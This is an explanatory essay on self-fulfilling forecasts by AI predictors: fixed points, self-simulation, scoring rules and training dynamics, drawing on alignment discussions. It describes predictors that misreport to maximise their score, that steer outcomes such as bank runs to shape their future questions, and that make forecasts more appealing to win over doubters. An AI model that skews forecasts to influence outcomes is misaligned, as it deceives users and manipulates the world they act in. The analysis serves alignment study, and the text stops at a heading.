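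*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a language model recalls a depth of reasoning suited to the general type of game, instead of working one out for the particular game, and keeps to it from round to round. If the same is true of forecasting, the depth at which a model stops could come from its training and depend little on the available computing power.

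### Putting in a stand-in for its own forecast

A predictor can avoid simulating itself by using a simpler stand-in. Maxwell imagines a monitoring program that detects when a simulation is using a lot of computing power without producing anything, and replaces it with a coarser one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a prior over predictions, which assigns a probability to each forecast the predictor might make. The predictor works out how people would react to each forecast and averages the results.

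If the predictor in the share-price example treats every forecast from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average chance of a higher close is 65%. Publishing 65% would raise the true chance to 72.5%. If the predictor instead uses the traders' estimate of 40% as the stand-in, it gets 60%, the same answer as a predictor that ignores its influence.

For the bank, the predictor might base its prior on its past forecasts for similar banks. If nine in ten of those were 10% and the rest were 90%, it arrives at about 20%. If they were evenly split, it arrives at 50%. This method takes little compute, since it needs only one estimate for each forecast on the list. But the predictor never compares its final answer with the stand-in, so the answer is self-consistent only by luck. Hubinger and colleagues do not consider the method necessarily dangerous, but they worry because nobody knows how the predictor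 would choose the prior.

A predictor can also combine a prior with a limited depth by averaging over how many steps its copy might reason. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) models beauty contest players who reason this way. A player who thinks that half the others are level 0 and half are level 1 expects an average of about 42 and picks 28, which is between the picks of a level-1 and a level-2 player.

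### Solving for a fixed point

A more deliberate method treats the forecast as an unknown. The predictor works out what would happen if it published 10%, then 20%, and so on, looking for a figure that would be accurate if published. This avoids the regress because each trial requires the predictor to model its readers but not to simulate itself.

Maxwell compares this to a well-known stock analyst who expects a company called Acme to still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, he realises that his column would make investors sell, and Acme would then no longer be overvalued. He drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after people read it. Maxwell stresses that ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra check, and that someone would have to add it.

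A learned predictor might acquire the check without anyone adding it, unlike a program that people write by hand. A 2022 post, *training goals for large language models*, suggests that a model able to simulate how people and machines produce its training text might notice the loop of simulations and output the fixed point directly. In the share-price example, each step in the series is half the previous one, so anyone who spots the pattern can go straight to 80% without working through every step.

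Even without such a pattern, finding a single probability that remains correct once it is forecast takes little computation. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that binary search is essentially enough. The predictor tries the midpoint of the range. If that forecast would make the true chance higher than the forecast, the predictor keeps the upper half of the range, and otherwise it keeps the lower half. As long as the true chance varies continuously with the forecast, the half it keeps must contain a point where the two are equal. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point.

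The result can still depend on arbitrary details of the search. For the bank, the midpoint between 0% and 100% is 50%, which is a fixed point, so the search stops there immediately. Simulation in depth would reach that answer only from a first guess of exactly 50%. If the programmer had limited the search to forecasts between 0% and 90%, the first midpoint would be 45%, the search would keep the lower half, and the answer would be 14.6%.

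Forecasts made up of many numbers are much harder to work out. Trying ten values for each of twenty share prices would mean checking 10²⁰ combinations. This problem belongs to a class of search problems called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method of finding it. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) cites a proof that finding a Brouwer fixed point is as hard as any problem in the class, even for only two numbers, if the answer can be required to any degree of precision. Checking an evenly spaced grid is enough when there are few numbers and a rough answer will do.

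These results concern the worst case, and many real response functions may be easier. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (2024) shows that the number of trials a search needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the map brings any two points closer together, as the share-price function does. Hubinger and colleagues say that a predictor that seeks the best approximation to a fixed point raises the same safety concerns as one that finds it exactly.

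A language model's forecast may be a whole document, which makes the search even harder. Binary search wouldn't work, because there is no midpoint between two annual reports. The model could look for a self-consistent set of probabilities over all possible reports, but there are far too many reports to list a probability for each. It seems more likely to settle a few important features, such as whether the report announces a profit, and predict the rest as usual.

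In theory, a predictor with unlimited computing power can include itself among the things it predicts. The usual ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, which forecasts a sequence of data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter ones. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the method is not among the programs it considers. Fallenstein and colleagues suggested letting all the programs consult a reflective oracle, so that the predictor could predict a world that includes it.

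*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) constructs an optimal predictor whose hypotheses can use its own forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that similar predictors exist, using an oracle that answers questions about a system that includes the oracle itself. In both cases, the oracle supplies the self-consistent answers. The theory therefore describes what an ideal predictor would output but gives no steps that a real predictor could follow.

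### Relying on a rule about itself

A predictor can also skip the simulation and use a rule of thumb, such as that its own forecasts always seem to come true. This rule alone doesn't help it choose a forecast, because every forecast satisfies the rule, just as every answer passes the engineer's check in the Predict-O-Matic story.

The rule starts to matter when the predictor also has a model of its readers. It then has two estimates of the same event, one from the rule and one from how readers are likely to react to the forecast, and these match only at a fixed point.

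In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell describes what could happen if the predictor tries to reconcile the two. Suppose it is about to forecast X but works out that announcing X would lead to X′. That contradicts the rule, so it changes the forecast to X′. But announcing X′ would lead to X″, so it changes the forecast again, and keeps going until it reaches a forecast that would come true. For the bank, this produces the same series of numbers as simulation in depth. The predictor doesn't have to simulate copies of itself, but it still needs a first guess.

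The rule can also mislead if a predictor earned its good record on rain and football, where forecasts don't affect the outcome. That record shows little about how its forecasts of bank runs would turn out.

### Revising the whole story

A predictor might draft an account of the coming month, rate how plausible it is, and keep changing the least plausible parts, rather than working forward in time. In the comments on his follow-up post, Maxwell gives an example with two machines. Machine A has evidence that machine B is extremely accurate, and that an important person will soon ask B for a forecast and act on it. A drafts a story about what will happen. If B's forecast turns out wrong in the story, A rates the story as implausible and changes the forecast. But the important person would act differently on a different forecast, so A has to change the events too. A stops revising when the forecast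 matches the events, so it reaches a fixed point even though no step in the procedure refers to one.

While writing this out, Maxwell partly changed his mind: "I don't think this would happen for sure." Changing the forecast to fit the events makes one part of the story more plausible, and so does changing the events to fit the forecast, but each change may undo the other. He still thought a good search would tend to end at a fixed point, since stories whose forecasts match the events are among the most plausible.

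The bank example partly supports both his argument and his doubt, and the outcome depends heavily on how the predictor revises. The story contains two numbers, the published forecast b and the resulting chance of a run, c. Depositors behave realistically if c = f(b), and the forecaster is accurate if b = c. A predictor that fixes one mismatch at a time, first setting c to f(b) and then b to c, goes through the numbers in the table above. Starting from 45%, it ends up at 14.6%.

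Now suppose the predictor scores the whole story by adding the squares of the two mismatches, and makes small changes that reduce the total. For any given b, the best c is halfway between b and f(b), which leaves a total of (f(b) − b)²/2. If b starts at 45%, this total falls as b rises, and the revisions end at 50%. They also end there from any other start between about 30% and 70%. On other curves, the revisions can get stuck at a forecast where the curve comes close to the diagonal without touching it, because every small change increases the total.

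Maxwell mentions two methods that are less likely to get stuck. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes the story worse, so that the search can move on from a half-plausible one. Beam search develops many stories side by side and drops the least probable. With a million stories, machine B could make a different forecast in each. The predictor would drop the stories in which B's forecast proved false and keep those in which it was self-fulfilling. This requires a million drafts, and since several kinds of self-fulfilling story may survive, the predictor needs some other way to choose among them.

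### Does any of this need self-awareness?

Some commenters had hoped to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies by building a predictor with no concept of itself. Maxwell replied that this would not be enough, because machine A in his example doesn't need such a concept. It only has to treat some predictor, present or future, as highly accurate. Even the stack of simulations requires only that A try to predict a machine that simulates itself.

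He seems right that self-awareness is unnecessary, but a story can be self-consistent and still be wrong. Suppose A concludes that B will announce an 85.4% chance of a run and that B's announcement will make this the true chance. If B is actually the same machine as A, B will probably say what A expects, and the forecast comes true. If B is a different system, it may announce 14.6%, and then A's forecast is far off. So a shared design matters here, whether or not A knows about it. (Several predictors that all model one another raise further problems, which matter for the proposals to remove the self-reference.)

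### Asking the same question again

The loop can also run outside the predictor, through repeated questions. Maxwell imagines operators who keep asking the same question of a predictor that has a record of its last answer and can work out how people would respond to that answer. They get a different answer each time and try to find out what is wrong, until the answers settle at a fixed point the operators weren't looking for. If the bank's first forecast is 45%, the next two are 44.0% and 42.9%, and so on down the same column of the table.

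Each round takes only one ordinary forecast, so this procedure is the easiest to build. But if the operators publish every answer, depositors react to each one, and the bank may fail before the answers settle. The answers may also never settle. *training goals for large language models* gives the example of a model that predicts a number and is then trained to predict the next one up. Over many rounds, the numbers rise without limit. If the count starts again from 0 after 9, the predictions keep cycling from 0 to 9.

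Abram Demski, who wrote the Predict-O-Matic story, described a more natural case in the comments on Maxwell's first post. Someone often asks the machine what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if he can see how. This makes his behavior slightly more regular. The machine learns his new habits, especially where its predictions worked well as suggestions, and his behavior becomes more regular still. Repeating this moves them toward a fixed point, even though neither is searching for one.

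Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, worked out a case in which the predictor doesn't represent its own influence. In each round it names one of two outcomes, A or B. If it names A, A follows 99% of the time, and if it names B, B always follows. The predictor assumes that B has some constant chance of happening, estimates that chance from past rounds, and names B with that probability. If it names B in a fraction q of the rounds, B happens in a fraction 0.01 + 0.99q, which is slightly more than q unless q is already 1. The estimate therefore rises slowly, and Kosoy concludes that the predictor will eventually name B every time.

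That is correct in the limit, but the predictor approaches the limit very slowly. If every past round counts equally, each new one barely changes the estimate. With Kosoy's numbers, the record would on average have to become about 10³⁰ times as long to halve the share of rounds in which the predictor names A. A predictor that gave more weight to recent rounds would approach the limit much faster.

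### Can a predictor know its answer before giving it?

In his first post, Maxwell objects to much of this. He argues that a predictor cannot have access to its forecast while still working it out, because that "would require time travel". The forecast is not among the predictor's inputs, so there is no loop if the developers keep the data fixed while it works and never feed an answer back in. The predictor may publish one forecast while its model of the world shows it publishing another, and nothing in ordinary prediction would correct the mismatch.

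Demski replied that the predictor might have become "relatively predictable-by-itself". It could predict its own output well, though imperfectly, just as it can predict anything else it has observed often enough. But he added that it can no longer predict its output in much detail if its forecasts change quickly, or if it starts to anticipate its own changes and changes again as a result.

Demski's reply is enough to answer the objection, since none of the procedures above needs exact knowledge. Suppose the predictor in the share-price example expects to publish something between 76% and 80%. The true chance then lies between 78% and 80%, so a rough guess about itself leads to a better forecast. Bunthut, a commenter who won the prize in the post's title, added that even a very crude rule about itself can turn out accurate. The predictor uses the rule to work out its answer, and so behaves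 as the rule describes. (Some rules also favour one fixed point over the others.)

Demski also thought that a predictor could partly foresee a process like repeated questioning and "jump ahead" to where it would end. Much of the movement toward the fixed point would then happen inside the predictor. He expected this to be haphazard, with much weaker guarantees than a proper search.

People also disagree about how well a learned predictor would know itself. A commenter called evhub argued that training favours simple models, so it should merge the machinery a predictor uses to make predictions with the machinery it uses to model itself. Keeping them separate would store the same information twice. Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically have special insight into itself. A file-compression program, for example, has no advantage in compressing its own source code. The comparison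 is weaker than it looks, because people write compression programs by hand, whereas training shapes both a neural network's predictions and its model of the world.

Even if evhub is right, merging the machinery does not remove the regress. A typical language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, so it cannot run a full copy of itself in a single step. It can do more by reasoning in writing, where each new step takes in everything written so far. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to let models solve problems that they could not solve in one pass. For example, a model could draft a forecast of 60%, reread it, consider how traders would react, and change it to 70% before giving its final answer.

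## What decides between several self-consistent answers?

A prediction problem can have more than one self-consistent answer. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, announcing an 80% chance of outcome A and a 20% chance of outcome B makes those the true chances, and so does announcing 30% for A and 70% for B. A predictor that simply reports what it believes has no reason to prefer either forecast, because each would match its beliefs once announced.

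A predictor that chooses the forecast with the best expected score picks 80/20 over 30/70, because forecasting 80/20 makes the outcome more predictable. Under the quadratic penalty, a correct forecast of p has an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for 80/20 and 0.21 for 30/70.

This preference depends on the scoring rule, and a different proper rule can reverse it. Suppose the developers add 0.2 to the penalty whenever A happens, regardless of the forecast. If the forecast can't affect A, as with the weather, the addition doesn't change which report is best, so the rule still rewards honest forecasts and is still proper. Here the forecast does affect A, and the average penalty becomes 0.32 for 80/20 and 0.27 for 30/70, so the new rule favours 30/70.

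### Is truthful reporting simpler to learn?

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to think that training would produce a predictor that reports its beliefs rather than one that maximises its score. Both kinds must estimate the chances, but the score-maximiser must also calculate what to report. Under a proper scoring rule, this extra calculation is unnecessary during training.

A truthful predictor and a score-maximiser might both estimate a 70% chance of rain. The truthful predictor reports 70%. The score-maximiser first works out the average penalty for reporting 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, finds that it is lowest at 70%, and reports 70% too. If training favours simpler predictors, it should favour the truthful one, which skips this extra step.

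The comparison is closer for the bank, which has fixed points at 14.6%, 50% and 85.4%. The predictor has no single estimate to report until it allows for the effect of its own announcement. Ignoring that effect is the simplest policy, but it usually gives a wrong answer. A predictor that allows for it may have to try several forecasts and estimate what would follow from each. After that, choosing the forecast with the best expected score takes little more work than choosing one that would come true.

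So the argument from simplicity is good against a predictor that adds a pointless search to every weather forecast, but much weaker against one that already compares possible announcements. It also doesn't help choose among the bank's three answers, since a truthful predictor could report any of them.

### What a score-maximiser would announce

Developers usually train language models with the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. For the bank, announcing either 14.6% or 85.4% gives a better average score (about −0.416) than announcing 50% (−0.693). The two outer answers tie because the curve is symmetric.

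But a score-maximiser wouldn't announce any of the three. If it raises its forecast slightly from 85.4%, the forecast becomes a little too high, which barely lowers the score at first. The run also becomes more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict and raises the score by more. The average score keeps rising until the forecast reaches about 93.6%, where the true chance of a run is about 89.1% and the average score is −0.360. By symmetry, announcing 6.4% when the true chance is 10.9% gives the same average score.

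Maximising the score therefore gives a wrong forecast and still leaves a tie. A slight change in the depositors' behaviour would break the tie. If an announcement of 0% left a 9% chance of a run instead of 10%, and everything else stayed nearly the same, the low forecast would score better. That one-point difference would decide whether the predictor announced that the bank was fairly safe or almost certain to fail.

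Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this kind of misreporting is normal. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest report is best), if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on special cases, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% gets the best expected score. The exceptions need a coincidence, such as a response function that is exactly flat at the fixed point. If L is the steepest slope of the response function, their results imply that the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most L/2 under the quadratic penalty and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. When L is 0.5, these bounds are 25 and 11 percentage points. For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows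 L can build a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error that small for every response function of a given steepness.

Even under the special rule, some fixed points score better than others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a fixed point between others can never score best. On a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore either the highest or the lowest, depending on which rule the designer chooses.

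In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), one participant thought that questions with a single self-consistent answer were probably safer. They are safer if the predictor reports fixed points, but a score-maximiser may not report them. For the organiser who spins a slightly faulty wheel to choose the day of her fair, f(p) = 0.01 + 0.98p, so only 50% is self-consistent. But announcing 100% makes the true chance 99%, which gives an average quadratic penalty of 0.01, against 0.25 for announcing 50%. Announcing 0% scores just as well as 100%, so the score-maximiser still has two outcomes to choose between.

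### When the choice is an accident

A truthful predictor has to choose between self-consistent answers some other way. Rubi and Johannes think it would most likely output the first fixed point it found or, if it knew of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. The choice could also depend on factors such as habit, the wording of the question, and beliefs about what forecasting systems tend to announce. These possibilities apply to the bank as follows.

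| Tie-breaker | Announced chance of a run | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| First answer found, searching upwards from 0% | 14.6% | Searching downwards from 100% |
| Starting guess of 45%, then repeated correction | 14.6% | A starting guess of 55% |
| Habit of answering 50% when unsure | 50% | Training that discourages the habit |
| Best expected logarithmic score among the fixed points | 14.6% or 85.4% | A slight asymmetry in the curve |
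| Belief that such systems expect the worst | 85.4% | A belief that they are reassuring |

The wording of a question can reverse the answer even if the predictor follows the same steps. Suppose it searches upwards from 0% and stops at the first self-consistent figure. When a journalist asks for the chance that the bank will close, it answers 14.6%. When she asks for the chance that the bank will stay open, the curve has the same shape, so the search again stops at 14.6%, which means an 85.4% chance of closing. Either answer would be correct if she published it, but the bank would probably survive after the first and close after the second.

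Oesterheld and colleagues describe a predictor of this kind as playing a game between two parts of itself. One part chooses a forecast to match the predictor's current beliefs, and the other revises those beliefs to match what would follow from the forecast. The game can settle only at a fixed point, and which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a predictor probably safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports its true beliefs and doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal.

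That seems right about the predictor's own aims, but it offers less protection against people who manipulate the question. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, could learn which wording produces the alarming answer and use it. The predictor's accuracy record would not reveal the trick, because the alarming forecast would come true.

A predictor might also break the tie by considering how each answer would affect its other forecasts. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor *myopic* if it judges each forecast only by how that forecast turns out. A predictor that isn't myopic might maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever be asked, and so favour outcomes that lead people to ask it many easy ones. If it minimised its total error instead, it would favour outcomes that lead people to stop asking. It might then choose to forecast an 85.4% chance of a run, because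 people would stop asking for forecasts about the bank if it closed.

Rubi and Johannes generally consider myopic predictors much safer, but they think it would be dangerous if a normally myopic predictor broke ties based on how its answer would affect future forecasts. It could do this without losing any accuracy on the current question. They doubt that training would produce such a predictor, since it is hard to see how training could remove concern for future forecasts everywhere except in ties.

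Past forecasts could matter in a similar way. A predictor might aim to be right in hindsight, and so act to make its earlier forecasts come true. If it announced 85.4% on Monday, it would have a reason to repeat that forecast on Tuesday, even if 14.6% were also self-consistent. Testing it on past records would not distinguish it from a predictor that aims only to be accurate at the time, because it cannot influence outcomes that are already fixed.

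### A belief that proves itself right

The tie-breaker can also be a belief the predictor holds about itself. Bunthut, who won John Maxwell's prize for explaining how a predictor without self-awareness could go wrong, gave an example. A predictor sits in a metal box on someone's desk. It doesn't know that it is the box, but it has a rough theory that the box always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips.

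The owner asks how likely her digital records are to survive for 100 years. The predictor infers that this depends on how hard she works to protect them, which depends on the box's answer. It can't simulate the box in detail, so it uses the rough theory to work out which answers would be self-fulfilling. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 30% and 80%, because a low answer discourages her from making backups and a high one encourages her. The predictor then works out which answer leads to more paperclips. If her digital records are insecure, she will keep more on paper and need more clips. It concludes that the box will answer 30%, which makes the true chance 30%, so it answers 30%.

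The box has now done what the theory predicted. As Bunthut put it, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple." The predictor achieved its only goal, which was to give the correct probability, and it had no goal of producing paperclips.

If the predictor had started with the theory that the box maximises sales of hard drives, it would have answered 80% and also been right. The evidence can't favour either theory, because they give the same answer when only one answer is self-fulfilling, and when several are, whichever theory the predictor holds comes true. Each success also adds to the record, so the predictor could become steadily more confident in a theory it adopted for no good reason.

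Not every belief confirms itself in this way. Suppose the predictor believed that the box would announce a 60% chance of a run. Depositors' reactions would make the true chance about 61.8%, so it would announce 61.8% and refute the belief. Only a theory that picks out one of the fixed points can confirm itself. When there are several fixed points, many theories could still determine the answer, including ones less strange than Bunthut's, such as a belief that forecasting systems tend to predict trouble for banks.

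People can be in a similar position. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. Someone who thinks she can improve will make the effort and become more competent, while someone who thinks she can't may never try. Each belief can be true and reasonable for the person who holds it. Someone who knew this could treat her belief about herself as a choice.

### Treating the forecast as a decision

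Abram Demski presented a theory of how to make that choice, called FixDT (short for fixed-point decision theory), on LessWrong in November 2023. He credited much of it to others, above all Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction. In the theory, an agent starts with a function b that gives, for any set of probabilities p it might adopt, the probabilities it thinks would then be correct. This is the agent's own picture of the response function. It must then follow two rules:

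- it may adopt only a p for which b(p) = p;
- among those, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the one whose likely results it values most.

Demski illustrates this with a news network that reports which banks are in danger. The network knows that its reports can start or prevent bank runs. It reports as accurately as it can, and if more than one report would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs. For the bank in the table, it would announce 14.6%.

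Demski hoped the theory could also cover ordinary actions. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to turn on when the robot is confident that the motor will turn on. The beliefs "the motor will run" and "the motor will stay off" are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot acts by adopting whichever has better results. On this view, a predictor that chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts by their results is acting on the world, even though it never issues a false forecast.

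Rubi and Johannes agree that a predictor would ideally choose the fixed point that is better for humanity. But somebody would have to give it a standard of what is better, which conflicts with the usual reason for building a predictor. Rubi and Johannes had themselves turned to predictors partly to avoid setting such a standard. The choice is easy when one forecast would save a sound bank. But if one self-consistent forecast helped tenants and another helped landlords, the network's editors would be making a political decision each time they published one.

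Demski is pessimistic about the theory for a different reason: the agent may never find out which fixed points it has. Suppose the network gives equal weight to the true curve and to a false theory that the chance of a run is always halfway between the announcement and 85.4%. If it averages the two, 85.4% becomes the only self-consistent forecast. The network announces 85.4%, and over many similar banks about that proportion fail. Both theories predicted this result exactly, so it counts against neither, and the network never learns that 14.6% would also have come true.

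Demski thinks an agent could at least learn about stable fixed points. Near one of these, the true chance lies closer to the fixed point than the forecast does, so the outcomes support theories that move the forecast towards it. The agent gets no such help near an unstable fixed point, which may be the best one available. In his example, a news network finds that widespread bank runs are a stable fixed point and calm is an unstable one. Each week about 5% more banks suffer runs than the network forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their figures. The executives then tell them to take 10% off every forecast. Demski objects that the published figures would no longer be probabilities, and that viewers who noticed the policy could add the 10% back.

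### Would readers accept the answer?

Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect fixed points to be fairly benign even if nobody selects them for their results. A forecast affects the world through the people who react to it. Suppose a system tells a shop owner that she will open a second branch and go bankrupt as a result. She won't open the branch, so the forecast isn't self-consistent. A self-consistent forecast that depends on her cooperation has to describe something she is willing to bring about.

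Selecting for futures that look good is usually dangerous, because a powerful system may find one that looks excellent but is terrible. They think the danger is smaller here, since the forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. Making it look better would gain nothing once people's behaviour had stopped changing. However, a score-maximiser might make the forecast much more appealing before reaching that point. The more reliably people follow a forecast, the more certain its outcome becomes, so the system would gain from adding appeal for as long as this won over remaining doubters.

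Rubi and Johannes also name two exceptions. People may not realise that their own actions will cause the bad outcome, or each person may have good reason to act in a way that harms everyone, as when a trusted system predicts a bear market (a long fall in share prices).

In the second case, suppose thousands of investors each hold 100 shares at $30, and the system predicts a price of $24 by the end of the month. An investor who sells before the price has moved much avoids a loss of nearly $600. If she holds on, the others will still sell and she will take the loss. So she sells, and so does everyone else who can. If the system had predicted a steady price, they might all have kept their shares and been better off. Every investor can see this and still be right to sell, because none of them can keep the price up alone.

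The reassurance works best when one reader controls the outcome and bears the consequences, as the shop owner does. The exception applies often, because questions with several self-consistent answers often involve crowds whose members do what they expect the others to do, such as depositors and investors. A forecast can be correct and everyone in the crowd can respond to it sensibly, even though another correct forecast would have left them all better off. Some of the people affected may never have read the forecast. If the fall in the share price leads the company to close a factory, its workers had no chance to reject the prediction by acting differently.

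## Why does training leave the choice open?

A habit, a starting guess or a belief about itself can determine which self-consistent answer a predictor gives. Training produces all of these, but developers may not be able to use it to instill the ones they want. Training corrects a predictor only by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and this comparison can come out the same whichever answer the predictor would choose. The reason depends on whether the predictor's own forecasts affected the outcomes it learns from.

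### Learning from past records

Suppose two predictors learn from 10,000 monthly bank records, all made before either predictor existed. Both can estimate how depositors react to a forecast, and both look for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. If several forecasts qualify, the first predictor gives the lowest and the second the highest.

Neither predictor's forecast for a month in 1998 can change what happened that month. If the evidence points to a 12% chance of a run, the response function is flat at 12%, so 12% is the only self-consistent forecast and both predictors give it. Their forecasts match in this way on all 10,000 records, so they get the same penalty. But when a newspaper starts to publish forecasts for the bank whose response function has three fixed points, the first predictor gives a 14.6% chance of a run and the second gives 85.4%.

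Other policies fit the records equally well. A predictor that does not account for its own influence would have output 12%. So would one that picks the forecast with the best expected score, because an honest forecast scores best when the forecast does not affect the outcome.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a language model's predictions never influenced the historical data it was trained on, so training did not reward the model for taking such influence into account. Training did not reward ignoring it either, because the data contain no case where the model's prediction should have influenced the world but did not. How the model predicts once its forecasts start to affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalizes, meaning how it extends what it learned to a new kind of case. More bank records would not settle this, because the two predictors would agree on those as well.

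Many past forecasts affected their outcomes, and a predictor can learn from records of them how depositors react. It can learn the whole curve this way without learning which fixed point to announce. Suppose a record shows that a newspaper put the chance of a run at 80% and that a run followed. The newspaper's figure is part of the evidence, like the size of the bank's reserves, and the predictor only has to estimate the chance of a run given that evidence. For our bank the right answer is 81.7%, whatever the predictor would have published in the newspaper's place.

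Hubinger and colleagues mention a closer case, in which a near predecessor of the model influenced the data. The model might treat its predecessor's forecasts as a precedent for its own. But if the predecessor also learned only from older records, its training left the same choice open, so the model would be copying an arbitrary answer.

Training can favor one of the two predictors even when both receive the same penalty. It starts from particular parameters and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some solutions more easily than others. People often describe this tendency as a preference for simple solutions.

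### Does simplicity favour a predictor that recognises itself?

Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, argued in 2019 that training should merge a predictor's forecasting machinery with its model of itself. He and John Maxwell disagreed partly about what training simplifies. Maxwell thought of training as compressing a set of data. If the data contain nothing about how the predictor works, there is no second copy of that information to remove.

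Hubinger replied that training simplifies the model, not the data. Once a model has learned to predict its own behaviour, it contains a second copy, whatever the data contain.

Maxwell allowed that a predictor might then predict itself unusually easily, but he did not think this meant it would recognise itself. A person can use one idea of how staplers work for every stapler she sees without thinking they are all the same stapler. Hubinger still disagreed.

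Maxwell seems right that sharing machinery is different from self-recognition, but sharing alone may be enough to make a predictor's answer depend on itself. Suppose the predictor uses its own machinery to predict what "the newspaper's forecasting system" will output. If it is that system, its answer depends on itself even without self-recognition. Hubinger's argument still requires the predictor to have learned about its own behaviour, which is easier to imagine for a language model whose training text includes the output of similar models.

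Even if Hubinger is right, simplicity does little to determine which answer the predictor gives. A rule that picks the lowest self-consistent forecast is about as simple as one that picks the highest, since the programs for the two rules could differ by a single word.

Another participant in the discussion argued that training on outcomes influenced by a predictor's own forecasts would favour predictors that take that influence into account. Maxwell had been thinking of training on fixed records, and this difference explained much of their disagreement.

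### Learning from outcomes the forecast affected

Now suppose the newspaper publishes the predictor's forecasts, and each month the developers train the predictor on whether a run followed. The effect of this training depends on how they calculate the slope of the score.

Every smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event can be written with a curve G, where G(p) is the average score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is p. Let g(p) be the slope of G at p, and g′(p) the rate at which that slope changes. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the average score is

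S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

This is the height at q of the line tangent to G at p. Because G curves upwards, the line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so the forecaster does best by setting p equal to q.

With a stop-gradient on the outcome, training treats q as a constant. Differentiating the score with respect to p gives g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p), and the two g(p) terms cancel. Since the true chance is in fact f(p), the average update is proportional to

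g′(p)(f(p) − p).

If training also counted the forecast's effect on the outcome, it would need a second term. The score changes by g(p) for each unit of change in q, and q changes by f′(p), the slope of the response function, for each unit of change in p. The term the stop-gradient omits is therefore

g(p)f′(p).

For the logarithmic score, g(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) and g′(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)). At the bank's upper fixed point of 85.4%, g is about 1.76 and the slope of the response function is 0.6, so the omitted term is about 1.06. The table gives both terms for several forecasts, and a positive number pushes the forecast up.

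| Forecast of a run | Update with stop-gradient | Omitted term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.13 | −0.85 | −0.98 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 85.4% | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 90% | −0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 93.6% | −0.76 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

With the stop-gradient, a forecast of 90% moves down towards 85.4%. Without it, the forecast rises until the two terms cancel near 93.6%, the exaggerated forecast a score-maximiser would choose.

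In practice, the developers see only whether a run happened, not f(p). At a forecast of 85.4%, each run pushes the forecast up by 1.17 and each month without a run pushes it down by 6.83. Runs happen in 85.4% of months, so the pushes balance on average. They also balance at 14.6%, where runs are rarer but each one pushes the forecast up by more. On average, the update therefore doesn't move the predictor from one fixed point to the other.

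### What the convergence theorem covers

Treutlein and Hudson, who are the Rubi and Johannes of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, prove that small updates of this kind converge to a fixed point under certain conditions. Their theorem assumes that the average update is known exactly. The other conditions are:

- the forecast starts close enough to the fixed point, and the steps are small enough;
- the scoring rule and the response function are smooth there;
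- g′ is positive at the fixed point;
- the slope of the response function there is less than 1.

The bank's two outer fixed points meet the slope condition, but the one at 50% does not, so training moves nearby forecasts away from it.

If a predictor starts at exactly 50%, luck in the early months could determine whether it ends up reassuring depositors or alarming them. Its forecast rises after the first run and falls after the first month without one, and small differences tend to grow from there.

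Developers can also keep a predictor fixed for a while, publish its forecasts, and then retrain it fully on the results. Perdomo and colleagues studied this in 2020 under the name *repeated risk minimization*. Treutlein and Hudson show that a predictor of a single probability outputs f(p) if it is fully retrained after announcing p. The bank forecast therefore goes through the same numbers that a predictor gets by simulating itself to increasing depth, but here depositors read every forecast. With one retraining a year, a forecast that started at 45% would take twenty years to reach 14.8%.

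Full retraining settles only if the slope is between −1 and 1, whereas small updates need only a slope below 1. With f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining alternates forever, just as repeated correction does. If each update moves the forecast a tenth of the way to the true chance, the forecast goes from 90% to 82%, then 75.6%, and settles at 50%.

Full retraining is guaranteed to converge from any starting point if the absolute value of the slope stays below some constant less than 1 everywhere. But such a curve has only one fixed point, so there is no choice to make. When a curve has several, the starting forecast affects which one retraining reaches, and usually nobody chooses that forecast deliberately. It comes from what the predictor learned earlier, often from records that didn't determine which fixed point to predict.

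### The same result as a game

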